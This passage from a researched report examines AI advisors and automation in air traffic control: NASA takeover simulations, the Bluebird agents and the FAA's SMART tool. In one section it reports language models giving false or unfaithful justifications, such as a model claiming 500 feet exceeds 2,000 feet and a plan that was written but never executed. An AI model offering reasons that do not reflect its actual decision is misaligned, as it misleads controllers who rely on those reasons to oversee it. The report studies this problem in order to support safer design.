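| Ghazanfari and colleagues' models | Write a radio message | 0.26 to 1.74 seconds | 11 to 74 metres |
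| Chang and colleagues' models, without special training | Extract an instruction's content | 2.3 to 4.4 seconds | 98 to 188 metres |
| SCOPE | Check a readback | 3.17 seconds | 135 metres |
| Chang and colleagues' slowest run, with extended reasoning on some cases | Judge a readback | 8.2 seconds | 350 metres |

The language models in the table did simpler tasks than resolving a conflict, so a full advisor could take longer. For a single answer, though, the controller is likely to be slower than the model. At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read, and in that time the aircraft get about 640 metres closer to each other.

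A delay of three seconds can matter when the task leaves little time. *SCOPE* concludes that an alarm could come in time, because the readback takes one to three seconds and the aircraft responds an average of 4.7 seconds after that. But the monitor can check the readback only after receiving it, so the controller would have on average only about a second and a half to notice the alarm and correct the pilot. The average of 17 seconds that Krauth and colleagues report from real radio traffic would leave more time.

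A fair measurement of delay has to cover the whole time from the start of the problem to the warning. *AIRHILT* (2025), a simulator for testing conflict warnings, records the time taken to recognize speech, make the model's decision and produce the spoken warning, as well as the total delay from the start of the conflict to the first audible sound. The controller or pilot still has to listen and act after that.

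#### Sounding right and being right

Ghazanfari and colleagues replayed the pilot's side of a conversation from a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay and had the models supply the controller's side. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded some of the replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for using call signs and for brevity but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. Showing the models a complete conversation from another flight made their replies more like a real controller's but not significantly more correct.

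The test put the models at a disadvantage because they had no radar picture or other information about where other traffic was. A human expert also rated correctness almost a point higher than GPT-5.5 did on the same sample of replies, but still rated it below call signs and brevity. Ghazanfari and colleagues worry that people check fluent messages less carefully. Their experiment did not test this, but it is a plausible danger for a controller with only seconds to judge an explanation.

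Standard language scores can hide the same weakness. Chang and colleagues gave eight models 500 real instructions and asked them to extract the action, the aircraft and details such as altitude. A standard score treats all details alike, so a model can lose little by getting one altitude wrong. The researchers therefore weighted each detail by how serious an error would be, using ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. If the missed details carry a share s of the total weight for an action, the new score is approximately

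score = 10^(−5s).

In one example, the altitude carries 32% of the weight and the answer gets it wrong. The answer would still score 0.68 on a weighted average, but it scores 0.02 on the new measure. GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on the standard measure and 0.541 on the new one, and got every required part right in only 44% of the instructions.

The researchers chose how steeply errors reduce the score, so 0.541 is not a probability that the model is safe. The new measure matched controllers' judgements better than the standard one, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.44. Better prompts and special training raised the results considerably. With detailed instructions and examples, the best model reached 0.707 on the new measure and 0.773 on the standard one. Newer models would probably score higher.

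Models often dropped the conditions attached to an instruction. "Climb after passing RIVER" is only a few words longer than "climb", but without the condition the pilot may climb immediately, perhaps into other traffic. An explanation that omits a condition could also read fluently and be as dangerous.

### When the stated reason did not produce the advice

An explanation can be true without being the reason for the advice. In TAPAS's flow-planning tool, a neural network chose the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate it produced the explanations. Because two programs can reach the same decision on different grounds, the tree might attribute a delay to one crowded sector when the network had responded to another.

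Language models can similarly separate decisions from reasons. The trained model in Xue and colleagues' study gave only a number for how far to turn. If a second model explained that decision, its explanation would be a guess. In Andriuškevičius and Sun's experiment, software checked which commands had removed a conflict, and a language model then wrote why each had helped or failed. Those reasons went into the notes for later conflicts, although the model already had the outcome when it wrote them.

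A language model that produces both the advice and the reason can still give a convincing justification that does not describe how it reached its decision, because it writes by predicting what text should come next. The justification can also be false. In one of Andriuškevičius and Sun's failed cases, Llama 3 wrote that a vertical separation of 500 feet was more than the required 2,000. In another, GPT-4o wrote a plan that told two aircraft to maintain their altitudes, but the agent meant to carry it out never sent those commands.

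A false reason can still be useful if the controller can check it, because an obvious error, such as a claim that 500 is more than 2,000, shows that something is wrong with the advice. A true reason that did not cause the advice is harder to catch because it matches the radar. Suppose the software gives aircraft C as the reason for climbing B, when it chose the climb because of a general bias towards climbs. The advice may be safe this time, but the controller will wrongly expect it to change once C has gone.

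Designers can test for this by removing C from the software's input and running it again. If the advice stays the same, C was probably not the reason. A resolver that takes 8 milliseconds could repeat the calculation 14 times, leaving out a different aircraft each time, in about an eighth of a second, so it could run the test before showing the explanation. A language model that takes 2.3 to 4.4 seconds per answer would need between half a minute and a minute, unless several copies ran at once. The test can also mislead, because if C and D each block the same manoeuvre, removing only one of them changes nothing.

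## Taking over from automation: simulations of shared control

A controller needs time to read an explanation, even when already handling the traffic. If software has been handling it, the controller may first have to find out where the aircraft are and what they are doing. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in use automates controllers' decisions. The evidence on takeovers therefore comes from simulators, most of it from NASA's Ames Research Center.

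NASA's simulations used a conflict-resolution algorithm by Heinz Erzberger, a researcher at the agency. It lists possible manoeuvres for a conflict, works out a full flight path for the first one, and checks that the aircraft can fly it without causing another conflict. If a check fails, it tries the next manoeuvre. It can send the result by data link straight to the aircraft's flight computer.

### One, two and three times normal traffic

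*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compared three ways of resolving conflicts. In the first, participants worked by hand. In the second, they could ask an algorithm for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. In the third, the algorithm resolved every conflict alone. Software detected the conflicts in all three conditions, and Homola told participants to trust that software completely.

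| | Normal traffic | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the airspace | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Losses of separation per half-hour run, by hand | 0.06 | 1.8 | 28.2 |
| The same, with solutions on request | 0.06 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| The same, algorithm alone | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Average workload by hand (1 to 7) | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Average workload with solutions on request | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Machine solutions altered or rejected | 9% | 7% | 3% |
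| Rated acceptability of the solutions (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Only four of the nine participants were retired controllers; the others were recent aviation graduates and a student. The algorithm ran each scenario only once, and it could act only from eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation, while people could act from twelve. Little can therefore be concluded from the small differences between the algorithm alone and people with its help. But the difference between either of these and manual work at triple traffic is too large for these limitations to explain.

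As traffic grew, participants altered fewer of the algorithm's solutions, much as MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice in the harder scenarios. But the participants also rated the solutions lower, so they probably just had less time to look for better ones.

The manual runs suggest what would happen if the algorithm failed at triple traffic, although nobody in this experiment had to take over from it. In the manual runs at that traffic level, people lost separation almost once a minute, even though software was still finding the conflicts for them and they had no other duties. One of the retired controllers gave up during both of these runs.

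### Four divisions of work over Cleveland

In 2012 NASA tested four ways of dividing the work in five adjoining sectors near Cleveland. Current FAA managers and one recently retired manager worked as the controllers. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues analysed how the controllers and the software dealt with 1,076 conflicts in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*.

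| Who resolved conflicts | Traffic | Altitude changes | Route or heading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, by voice, with a conflict probe like URET | Normal | 83% | 10% |
| Controller, by voice, with a tool for trying out new paths | 20% more | 82% | 7% |
| Controller, who could request a machine solution and send it by data link to half the aircraft | 50% more | 61% | 32% |
| Mostly software, with the controller handling exceptions | 100% more | 19% | 75% |

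The researchers added traffic at each step because they feared the controllers would otherwise have too little to do. The four conditions therefore cannot show how automation alone affects workload or safety. Reported workload rose with the number of conflicts, the number of aircraft climbing or descending, and the number of aircraft without data link.

#### Why controllers rejected more than half the solutions

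In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues looked more closely at the third condition, which had caused problems with both safety and acceptability. Controllers requested a machine solution for 22% of the conflicts they saw. They accepted 118 of the 258 solutions (46%) and rejected the rest.

Participants in the thesis altered or rejected far fewer solutions, less than one in ten, perhaps because every aircraft had data link and was under their control. Over Cleveland, controllers rejected 74% of the solutions that moved an aircraft without data link, which they had to instruct by voice, and 47% of those that moved an aircraft with it. They rejected 75% of the solutions for aircraft under another controller, which required coordination, and 51% of those for their own.

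After rejecting a solution, controllers most often tried moving the other aircraft in the pair. They rated their confidence in the tool at 5.5 out of 7, and all five ranked it first or second among the tools they had. They therefore probably rejected many solutions more because of the effort of carrying them out than because they distrusted them.

#### Turning when a controller would climb, and waiting when a controller would act

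In the fourth condition, software resolved most conflicts itself. It rarely changed an aircraft's altitude, while controllers still did so in roughly a quarter or more of the conflicts they handled. A controller can easily hold a climbing aircraft below another one and let it continue a minute later, but step climbs like this are awkward to send by data link.

The software also waited until eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation to act, whereas controllers tended to act soon after the conflict appeared. Mercer and colleagues found no evidence that waiting did harm, but it could still confuse a supervisor. If a conflict is nine minutes away and the software has done nothing, it may be waiting or have failed. Controllers could block the software from acting on a particular aircraft, and one who did so at nine minutes might be taking over a conflict that the software was about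 to solve.

### The exceptions that come late

*Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, describes another NASA simulation, with eight sectors, storms, arrival schedules and sometimes more than 60 aircraft in a single sector. The software sent its own solution to a conflict if the solution needed a turn of no more than 60 degrees, an altitude change of less than 2,200 feet and a speed change of no more than 50 knots. Otherwise, a box on the display turned yellow and the controller had to solve the conflict.

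If less than three minutes remained, a separate program sent an emergency turn to one or both aircraft. The controller then had to put them back on their routes.

Over 12 hours of simulated traffic, aircraft lost separation 42 times. In every case, the software had detected the conflict less than three minutes beforehand or not at all. 69% of the cases involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending. In 22 of the 42 cases, an emergency turn had either caused the loss of separation or failed to prevent it.

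This is a serious problem for management by exception. The software dealt well with conflicts it detected early, when a controller would have had plenty of time to take over, but it mostly needed help when little time remained. The controllers also said that spotting an imminent conflict without the software would have been almost impossible.

Sometimes the controllers and the software worked against each other. One controller complained that the software turned an aircraft right while it was turning left to rejoin its route. A crew could then get opposite orders from a controller and a machine, as happened at Überlingen.

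When the researchers asked whether controllers should become responsible for a conflict once they intervene, 16 of 18 responses were yes and two were blank. Controllers were less certain in their written comments. One called it "a VERY grey area" if the computer leaves only a minute or two. Controllers who had been underworked most often wanted to take back climbs and descents, then short-term conflicts.

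### How quickly controllers act on a conflict they did not find

Of these NASA studies, an experiment from 2015 comes closest to measuring a takeover time. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues had eight retired controllers work the same sector in two ways. In one, the radar display stayed empty until software detected a conflict, then showed all the traffic with the conflicting pair highlighted. In the other, the controllers watched the traffic as usual and pressed a key when they found a conflict.

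| Controller issued a solution within 30 seconds | Software found the conflict | Controller found it |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 49% | 59% |
| Normal traffic | 46% | 56% |
| 20% more traffic | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| At least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

Some of the difference may be an artefact. When the traffic reappeared, the aircraft labels could overlap, and controllers may have had to tidy the labels before reading them. In the other condition, a controller who pressed the key late would have seemed to respond faster. But controllers who had found a conflict themselves sometimes delayed the solution on purpose to fit it into a larger plan, which made them seem slower.

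Controllers also worked differently when software found the conflict, in a way that measuring their speed alone would not show. They mostly fixed the conflict straight away, and Mercer and colleagues suspect that they gained just enough awareness of the traffic to do so safely.

This was still not a full takeover, because the software had only found the conflict and had not turned any aircraft or started on a plan that the controller had to understand. None of the studies described here measured how long controllers took to give their first sound instruction after being asked to take over traffic that software had been directing.

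Taking over from automation is also roughly comparable to relieving a colleague at a shift change. At Maastricht, according to de Rooij and colleagues, the incoming controller gets a short briefing and forms a first picture of the traffic and a plan within one or two minutes. The colleague can point out which flights need attention and which have already been turned to solve a conflict. Controllers get no such briefing from software unless its designers build one in.

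### Five steps of a takeover

A takeover can be broken into five steps:

1. Notice the request.
2. Rebuild a picture of the traffic.
3. Work out what the software was doing, and why.
4. Choose a solution.
5. Give the instruction.

If the software reasons differently from the controller, the second step might take longer because the aircraft are not where the controller would have put them. For example, after the NASA software has been working for an hour, a controller used to separating aircraft by altitude might find several off their routes at the same level. The first and last steps need not take any longer.

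The third step is probably impaired most. In an earlier example, the software chose to turn aircraft A behind B because a third aircraft, C, blocked the other side. Suppose the software hands this conflict back before A has started its turn. A controller who would have chosen the same turn can order it. One who would rather send A in front of B has to find C first, or may turn A towards it. After finding C, the controller still has to start the fourth step again.

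How much this matters depends on when the request comes. For the two crossing jets, the table shows the turn needed to keep them 5 miles apart if the controller takes 30, 60 or 90 seconds to issue it and the aircraft responds 17 seconds later. Thirty seconds is close to the typical time in the 2015 experiment, and the longer times are guesses at what the second and third steps might add.

| Time to loss of separation at the request | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
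|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 7° | 8° | 8° |
| 3 minutes | 20° | 25° | 32° |
| 2 minutes | 32° | 47° | 87° |
| 1 minute | 87° | Impossible | Impossible |

With eight minutes left, a controller loses almost nothing by spending an extra minute on the software's reasoning. With two minutes left, that extra minute turns a sharp but flyable manoeuvre into one that no airliner could complete in time. The controller would then do better to skip the third step and check only that the new instruction is safe.

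An explanation could shorten the third step, but it has to come early. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites a driving study in which people liked an early warning with an explanation best, and liked an early warning without one better than an explanation that arrived with the request to take over. Controllers may differ from drivers, and people may not respond best to the warning they like best, but the result is consistent with the need to explain early. Software could show its plan while it is still in control, so that the controller has less to work out if they have to take over.

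### Splitting the flights

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Maastricht have proposed dividing the work differently, with software directing some of the flights in a sector from entry to exit and the controller directing the rest. The controller could take back any flight at any moment. De Rooij and colleagues would start by giving the software "basic" flights, which need little monitoring or thought, while the controller kept practising on the others.

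The difficulty is a "mixed" conflict, between one of the software's aircraft and one of the controller's. De Rooij and colleagues describe three ways to settle it:

- The controller solves it by hand, or gives the second aircraft to the software as well.
- The software proposes a solution, under management by consent or by exception.
- The software steers its own aircraft around the controller's.

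Mixed conflicts could be very common. Twenty flights make 190 possible pairs. If the software directs ten flights and the controller directs the other ten, the software directs both aircraft in 45 pairs, the controller directs both in another 45, and each directs one in the remaining 100. NASA's 2012 simulation had a similar split, but it was based on equipment. Half the aircraft had data link, and half of the conflicts were between an aircraft with it and one without.

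Delegating half the flights relieves controllers of only about a quarter of the aircraft pairs if they have to settle every conflict between a delegated flight and one of their own, but about three-quarters if the software settles those conflicts by moving its own aircraft. The software's solutions may then be less efficient, because the best one may have been to move the controller's aircraft. Choosing the flights well would help, since two aircraft that never share a level or a crossing point cannot conflict. But delegating only flights with no problems would save little work, because controllers already give such flights little attention.

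A mixed conflict, between a flight delegated to software and one the controller is handling, also requires a small takeover. In an earlier Delft experiment, six controllers could delegate individual flights, and they seemed to pay less attention to the ones they had delegated. When a mixed conflict arises, they have to reassess the delegated flight. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the software should put these conflicts on a watch list early, as the planning controller at Maastricht now does for a colleague.

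They also planned an experiment to measure part of this delay. Controllers would first solve a traffic problem on a still picture. The researchers would then add flights directed by software, which the controllers could not move, and time how long they took to find and solve any new conflicts. The method imitates a controller who has completely forgotten about these flights, although flights do not suddenly appear like this in real traffic.

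### An assistant for routine tasks

A more cautious design leaves all conflicts to the controller. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a digital assistant that researchers at ENAC developed with NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. CODA can take over routine work, such as changing a flight's transponder code or preparing a standard arrival route, but it may not act on a flight involved in a detected or suspected conflict.

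The display has one column for the controller's tasks and one for CODA's, and a task moves across when its owner changes. CODA has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In the third, it takes the task unless the controller vetoes it. The second and third modes are again management by consent and management by exception, applied to less dangerous work.

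CODA sets its mode using three measures: traffic, the number of pending tasks, and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from physiological and behavioural signals. It rates each as 1, 2 or 3, both now and for the near future, and takes a weighted average of the two ratings. If traffic is medium now (2) and is expected to be high soon (3), equal weights give 2.5. The highest of the three averages determines the mode. To prevent constant switching, CODA steps up at a higher score than it steps down, and the score must hold for a minimum time before the mode changes.

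CODA may use its third mode only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. If the sensors lose their signal, it goes back to asking for approval or, depending on the settings, only informing the controller. A loose sensor could therefore mean that a controller has to take over routine work in the busiest part of a shift. The rule is meant to be cautious, but returning tasks gradually would be safer.

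#### What the controllers said about timing

The team showed its designs to expert controllers in three workshops. The first prototype allowed five seconds for a veto. At the last workshop, controllers called this "much too short" and said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it.

The controllers asked to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because these changes affect how they plan their traffic. One said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". They did not want to spend time checking the assistant's work, and they preferred to see its actions on the radar display, with a symbol beside anything it had changed.

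Only two controllers attended that workshop, and they were commenting on a prototype, so the exact numbers are preliminary. The numbers also apply to routine tasks, where a delay does little harm. Software that resolves conflicts could not always give five minutes' notice, because it detects some conflicts less than three minutes in advance.

### Delegating flights or taking over on demand

If software runs the whole sector and hands over only the problems it can't solve, the controller has to rebuild the traffic picture under time pressure, and the NASA results suggest that the hardest problems would arrive late. If the controller and the software split the flights, the controller knows part of the traffic well and usually has to catch up on only one or two aircraft. The controller can also choose a quiet moment to take a flight back. But throughout the shift, the controller has to deal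 with conflicts between their own aircraft and those the software directs, and keep track of who is directing which aircraft.

No experiment described here compares the two ways of sharing control under the same traffic. On present evidence, splitting the flights between the controller and the software looks safer when the software has trouble with a single conflict, because the controller has less of the traffic picture to rebuild.

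The advantage shrinks if the software fails altogether. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 flights. If the sector has 15 and the software directs six of them, the controller can take those six back, with some effort. But delegation is also meant to let a sector hold more traffic. If the controller keeps 15 flights and the software directs ten more, a failure leaves the controller with 25, ten of them unfamiliar. Delegation can therefore reduce workload or increase capacity, but any traffic beyond what the controller could handle alone needs a backup other than the controller.

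## AI advisors approaching and entering service: Project Bluebird and the FAA's SMART

In Britain, Project Bluebird gives experimental software agents a version of the test that trainee controllers take, to assess whether they are good enough to direct or advise on real traffic. The agents have to work within the time a controller has, and they have not yet handled live traffic. In the United States, the FAA has already put an AI system called SMART into service. It advises the people who plan traffic flows, hours before a controller has to keep the aircraft apart. SMART therefore has far more time than the Bluebird agents, but its advice passes through several people before it affects a controller.

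### A digital twin of British airspace

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en-route air traffic control in the UK. Its digital twin, BluebirdDT, simulates real airspace and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Because wind, climb rates and pilots' reactions vary, the twin is probabilistic and can produce a range of likely paths for an aircraft instead of one.

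For the test, the team used the twin to recreate exercises from NATS's training college, set in a fictional sector called Medway. To check the copy, they fed in the clearances that trainees had given on the college's simulators and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, the average errors in the three test exercises were at most about a quarter of a mile horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. In the worst exercise, 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 miles or 500 feet. The team checked these deviations by hand to make sure none had added or removed a conflict.

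### Grading software like a trainee

NATS trainees begin with a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises. Instructors grade them on six competencies. Bluebird's version grades agents on four of these, leaving out communication and human factors because the agents send commands straight to the simulator instead of talking to pilots.

Agents can practise on the course exercises but don't see the three half-hour test exercises in advance. An instructor watches each run and writes a detailed report. A certified assessor then considers all the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor may forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of errors.

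The team tested two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts them in search of safe, efficient paths that end at the agreed exit.

| Competency | What it requires | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
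|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Separation that holds even without further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate headings, timely climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Plans that allow for later traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

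Hawk improved because its developers could act on the assessors' comments. In January the assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their exit levels, and short-term plans that did not always account for the bigger picture. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance for climbs and descents. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

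The team also checked whether instructors could grade software consistently. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed as closely about the agents as about the trainees. This agreement is reasonable, but with only three exercises per test, a different instructor might have changed a borderline grade.

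### Keeping aircraft apart without ensuring separation

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let aircraft come too close to each other. The assessor found no losses of separation in Falcon's exercises, but did find several situations in which safety "was not ensured". Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

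Suppose aircraft A has to climb from 31,000 to 35,000 feet across the path of B, which is level at 33,000. The software predicts that A will be safely above B while the two are still eight miles apart, so it clears A for the whole climb. The prediction may well be right, but if the crew starts climbing a minute late, the two jets can use up the entire margin in that time. A trainee controller learns to stop A at 32,000 feet until the two have passed, which works however slowly A climbs and even if the radio fails.

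A controller could also take over more easily from an agent that controlled traffic this way. If the agent stopped working, the clearances it had already given would keep the aircraft apart while the controller worked out the situation. The safety grade therefore measures a protection that matters a great deal when help comes late, and that a simple count of losses of separation would have missed.

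The test does not show whether either agent would make a good advisor, because both worked alone. Nobody had to judge their proposals, understand their reasons or take traffic back from them. The separate grades do give future users some idea of where an agent is weak, and Procter and Rouncefield think knowing this can make even an imperfect tool useful.

### How Mallard searches for a plan

A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, also follows rules but simulates each solution before using it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agent for "systemised" airspace, where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft stay within a mile of their lane, which keeps those in opposite outer lanes at least 5 miles apart.

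Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It plans the most efficient flight for each aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates up to an hour ahead, including cases with different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's relative directions and speeds and by whether they are level, climbing or descending.
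4. It applies the first suitable strategy from a ranked list, changing only the parts of the two flight plans that caused the conflict.
5. It simulates the whole sector again. If there is still a conflict, it tries to solve that one too, up to a limit of three changes in a row. If this fails, it undoes the latest change and tries the next strategy.
6. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft safely apart, and issues each clearance when the conditions for it are met.

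The general list starts with moving two head-on aircraft into separate lanes, then a descent, a climb, an exchange of levels while the aircraft are in separate lanes, and matching speeds so that one follows the other. To keep the search from looping, Mallard may not reverse a change until the conflict that prompted it has passed. For instance, after moving an aircraft to the right, Mallard can move it further right but not back to the left.

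Most of Mallard's later clearances depend on positions instead of clock times. For example, it might return an aircraft to its route once that aircraft has passed the other one. If the pilot was slow to turn, the aircraft rejoins later, so the plan does not go out of date as quickly as a fixed solution.

#### When no strategy works

If every combination fails, Mallard immediately sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. The controller then has to take over a problem that the software could not solve, when both aircraft are already changing level and their agreed exits have been abandoned. The published algorithm does not simulate this last manoeuvre. Kent and colleagues count any use of it in testing as a failure.

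Looking an hour ahead should reveal many of these problems while there is plenty of time to call a person. Problems found late would mostly come from surprises, such as a pilot turning the wrong way, and in those cases the length of the search matters. With five strategies for each conflict and up to three changes in a row, Mallard might have to run 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 further simulations before its search ends without a solution. These would take about 16 seconds at a tenth of a second each (an invented figure), or more than two and a half minutes at one second each.

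Even the faster search would take most of the 23 seconds available in the earlier 15-degree turn example. Mallard rules out many combinations early, and running simulations in parallel would also save time. The team has not yet measured Mallard's speed across the full set of exercises. A designer could also have the system alert the controller when the search starts to run long, instead of waiting for it to fail.

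### Whether controller-like reasoning removes the mismatch

Mallard has an advantage in explaining its advice. Its search record might show that a lane change brought aircraft A too close to aircraft C, so it tried a descent instead. That comparison can serve as the explanation, and it is also what produced the advice. In walkthroughs, British controllers and instructors said that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own.

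Mallard resembles controllers in general, but a particular controller may still disagree with it. It tries strategies in one fixed order for each type of conflict, while MUFASA's controllers varied widely. If Mallard tries a descent before a climb and both would work, a controller who prefers the climb will always get the descent. Kent and colleagues propose asking controllers which strategies they would have chosen. Their answers could improve the order but, as with CORA's ranking, could not make it suit everyone.

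Mallard can also suggest a familiar manoeuvre for an unfamiliar reason. For example, it may have rejected a lane change only because the change led to a conflict with aircraft D in a simulated radio failure. A controller who sees an ordinary descent will probably assume the reason is a usual one. Mallard also stops at the first plan that works, so if the controller asks why B should not climb, the answer may be that the software never checked.

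Hawk's grades show the risk of trusting software too far because it works like a human controller. Its rules came from experts, and instructors scored its controlling technique above Falcon's because they recognised it, but it still failed on safety twice. Familiar-looking software may also get less scrutiny than it needs, as Westin feared for advice that copied controllers' own solutions.

Mallard's design makes a mismatch with the controller's reasoning easier to understand but does not remove it, and understanding it still takes time. For live work, the team proposes a sparse display of planned paths, clearances ready to issue and suggested solutions. The full search history would be available on request, mainly for training and review. Keeping the live display sparse seems sensible given how little time controllers have. The team has prototypes of both displays but has not yet tested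 how well controllers work with them.

Mallard also depends on aircraft keeping to fixed lanes. If severe weather forces them off, control would go back to people or other tools, probably at one of the busiest times of the day.

### A hypothetical trial with live traffic

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a published case study, can easily make Bluebird seem further along than it is. It describes an agent that learned by trial and error in the simulator and now advises a controller in a London sector, who approves each clearance and speaks to the pilots.

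This trial is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that a machine-learned agent has qualified to advise controllers. The case study describes it as a "plausible near-future scenario" and notes that the agent is still in simulation. It also states that the agent has completed the trainee test, but the published results cover only Hawk and Falcon, neither of which passed. A later question in the case study is whether such an agent should take the same test.

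It does raise practical problems that a real trial would face. The agent continually estimates its future score from the current situation, and a sudden drop in this estimate could warn the controller. But the score also rewards staying on route, so a drop might only mean that a detour is coming. Old or missing radar data could make the advice unreliable without any obvious sign to the controller or the agent.

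### SMART advises the planners

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA announced in June 2026 that it had chosen the software company Air Space Intelligence to build SMART and a new system for managing traffic flows (FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026)). The 12-year contract is worth about $875 million.

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules, flight paths and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends other routes or departure times. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. The FAA says SMART finds "potential conflicts", by which it means clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, not pairs of aircraft about to lose separation.

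SMART began limited operations around three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026. On 10 November the FAA announced its expansion to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres, as reported in AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington study the recommendations and forward them to the national Command Center in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Airlines can then accept or refuse the new routes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

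#### The case for SMART

Officials present SMART mainly as a way to reduce delays. When it launched, FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the tool was not meant to improve safety. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision" and that it helps traffic managers think several moves ahead.

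The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That amounts to 30 hours of flying time saved and an average of fewer than four reroutes a day, but use was uneven. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights had accepted new routes around weather on 4 November alone, and that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

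These figures show that people are using the advice, but not whether traffic as a whole moved better. A fair test would compare similar days with and without SMART and include the flights that didn't change route. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure controllers' opinions, because local managers decide whether to accept the advice.

#### Objections from the union and Congress

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said that it had played no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not "speak to its effect" on controllers (WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). The union did not call the tool unsafe, but problems can arise when developers give too little thought to controllers' needs, as happened with URET.

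In October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until the agency had answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. They had heard that some frontline staff had only days' notice of the launch, or none, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Democrats on the House transportation committee separately asked for a government audit, partly because they feared SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Officials say testing, employee training and assessments came before the wider rollout, according to Davis.

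In November, 24 House Democrats objected that the FAA had expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. They also cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Their letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributed the ground stop to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a contributor, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

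FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because the industry wanted to try it on more routes. Asked which benchmarks would show it was ready, he named none, but said a safety officer was part of the effort and SMART ran separately from controllers' systems (MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*).

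The fear that SMART will invent information applies more to a model that writes text than to a forecasting tool, though a forecast can also be badly wrong. The complaint about validation is stronger, because keeping SMART separate from the controllers' systems limits the harm it can do but does not show that its advice is good. The FAA also has not said publicly what result would have made it delay the expansion.

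### What a longer horizon changes

A traffic manager who has hours to decide is under almost no time pressure. They can spend ten minutes studying a recommendation, phone a colleague and still change a flight's route before it takes off, so spending 20 seconds reading an explanation makes no practical difference.

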